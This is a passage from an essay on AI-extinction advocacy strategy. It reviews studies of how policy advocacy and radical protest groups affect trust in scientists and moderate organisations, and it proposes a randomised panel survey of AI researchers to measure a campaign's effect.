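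His credibility was about equally high in five of the six versions and fell only when he called for nuclear power. Trust in climate scientists generally didn't differ clearly between the versions. Asking for a specific policy didn't by itself reduce trust in him, since his call for limits on power plants was just as specific. Readers seem to have reacted to which policy he chose. With about 200 people per version, the experiment could have missed a small loss, and reading one post by a stranger is very different from following a campaign for months.

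The journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden for US president in October 2020 did much more damage. In an experiment published in 2023, Floyd Zhang told a random subset of 4,260 Americans about the endorsement. The news greatly reduced Trump supporters' trust in *Nature* and also lowered their trust in scientists generally. It made them much less likely to request the journal's articles on Covid vaccines when Zhang offered them. Biden supporters trusted *Nature* slightly more, but mostly not by enough to rule out chance. The endorsement hardly changed what anyone thought of either candidate.

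The two results don't conflict, because Kotcher's scientist spoke about his own subject, while *Nature* took a side in an election. A warning about extinction is closer to what Kotcher's scientist did. The organisers of the superintelligence statement also made it hard to mistake for a party endorsement by including both Bannon and Rice. But advocates can't fully control whether a warning seems partisan. After the President called the danger a hoax and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development, a scientist could sound partisan by repeating a warning that hadn't seemed partisan before.

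Both experiments measured trust among the public, and researchers may judge a colleague by other standards. They can check the claim, they may compete for the same grants, and a policy that restricts their work affects them personally. Kotcher's readers found the scientist less credible when he advocated nuclear power, and AI researchers might react the same way to a colleague who calls for stopping AI development. A 2021 study by Viktoria Cologna and colleagues surveyed climate scientists and found that most supported policy advocacy by climate researchers. But scientists who approve of advocacy in general may still lose respect for a colleague who campaigns to close their laboratory.

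### Blunt groups and moderate ones

Perhaps some groups could warn the public as bluntly as possible while others maintain good relations with researchers and officials. Whether this helps depends on the radical flank effect, which is the change in support for moderate groups caused by more extreme groups in the same cause. The extreme groups may make the moderates look reasonable, or they may discredit the whole cause.

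Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested whether a radical group can help moderates in the same movement, in two online experiments with 2,772 people, published in 2022. Participants read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement, and some also read about a radical one. Reading about the radical group increased support for the moderate group, which seemed less radical by comparison even though its description hadn't changed. Radical tactics such as destroying property had this effect, but radical goals didn't.

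MIRI's goal of a worldwide shutdown is among the most radical in this debate, but its tactics are books, essays and meetings with officials. If that result carries over, MIRI does little to make moderate groups look better, and protesters who chain themselves to OpenAI's gates do more.

Other studies found harm. In experiments that Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff published in 2020, extreme protests such as blocking highways and vandalism reduced support for the protesters' movement, because onlookers thought the protesters immoral and felt less in common with them. Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza studied a 2016 riot in Barcelona that happened during a survey. People interviewed after the riot were about 12 percentage points less likely to support 15-M, a largely peaceful anti-austerity movement, than people interviewed before it.

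These findings may differ because radicals help moderates only when people can tell the two apart, and otherwise hurt them. Simpson and his colleagues described the two groups separately to participants, whereas Barcelona's residents had to decide for themselves whether rioters belonged to 15-M. In Britain, Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil blocked a London motorway for several days in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a much older and milder group that few would confuse with it. The researchers didn't randomly assign who heard about the protest, so the link might have another cause.

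Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the pause letter hurt people who made more moderate demands. He didn't sign it but was at first glad it existed. He later decided he had been wrong, because for years opponents had used the letter "as a club" against anyone who worried about advanced AI, as if they had all wanted a pause in 2023. He also thinks it weakened the one-sentence statement on extinction that followed in May. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed that statement anyway, but we can't know how many more would have signed without the letter.

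A staff member at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, thought the Future of Life Institute had started a public conversation in the European Union with steps like the pause letter, and that this made policymakers' talks with a quieter group, The Future Society, more productive. But the same person worried that calls for a pause could backfire with the experts policymakers are likely to defer to. If both effects are real, a blunt group would help its allies with officials but hurt them with researchers.

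The same argument arose in 2023 over Conjecture, a London AI company whose head, Connor Leahy, had signed the pause letter. Critics within the AI safety community wrote that his outreach to policymakers and the media was alarmist and might make existential risk as a whole less credible. Someone replied that the outreach might make moderate calls for regulation sound more reasonable, as the chemist Linus Pauling's activism had done for nuclear disarmament. Pauling sued the government over nuclear tests and picketed the White House under Kennedy, which made mainstream campaigners seem moderate by comparison.

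Neither side had measured anything, and the critics didn't show that any researcher had thought less of other safety groups because of something Leahy said. The comparison with Pauling is generous to Leahy. Pauling already had a Nobel Prize in chemistry when he picketed the White House, so people who disliked his politics still had to take him seriously as a scientist. Hinton would be a closer match.

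By the end of 2026 the division of work existed, planned or not. In a second essay, on 30 November, Amodei called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland's (2026) *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* praised him for writing it but argued for pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US was serious about negotiating a slowdown. Amodei's plan looks moderate by comparison. But the attacks on METR suggest that hostile commentators ignore such distinctions and may give a group that tests models the same label as one that wants to stop them.

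### Surveying researchers before and after a campaign

A panel study, which surveys the same people repeatedly, could answer most of this. The team would choose researchers at random from recent authors at the main AI conferences and pay them to take part. The invitation wouldn't mention extinction, so that the study didn't attract only people with strong feelings about the subject. Nobody outside Coxon's circle knew he was about to resign, so the team would need to run the survey every few months instead of waiting for a campaign to be announced.

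The questions should measure trust in particular speakers separately from belief in the risk. Respondents could say how willing they would be to read a technical paper from MIRI, METR or a university group, and whether they think each argues in good faith. Zhang's method of offering articles is better still, because requesting a paper takes more effort than expressing respect. The team could also show everyone the same summary of an experiment and randomly vary the group credited with it. Including both blunt and moderate groups would also test for a radical flank effect.

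Comparing trust before and after a campaign isn't enough to isolate the campaign's effect, since trust may change for other reasons, such as the release of a new model or a hack. In a hypothetical example, a team about to begin a campaign shows its main video to a random half of the panel.

| Researchers | Would read MIRI's paper before | Would read it after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown the video | 60% | 50% | −10 points |
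| Not shown the video | 60% | 58% | −2 points |

Willingness fell by 10 points among people shown the video and by 2 points among those who weren't, so 8 points of MIRI's loss here came from the video. If some of the second group saw it anyway, the true effect would be larger. With 500 people in each group, and about a fifth of them changing their answer between surveys, 8 points is roughly the smallest difference the study could reliably detect. At the 15 percent response rate AI Impacts got in 2023, the team would need to invite about 6,700 researchers, a third as many as AI Impacts did. It would have to invite more to allow for dropouts, and check whether those who left had trusted MIRI less to begin with.

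The study would miss smaller losses, but those may not matter much for strategy. In the earlier example where expert assent multiplied public pressure, the campaign backfired only if assent fell by more than three eighths. From 60 percent, that is a drop of more than 22 points, which even this modest panel would easily detect. The team should survey the researchers again six months later, because annoyance that fades within a week is much less of a problem than resentment that lasts until the next warning.
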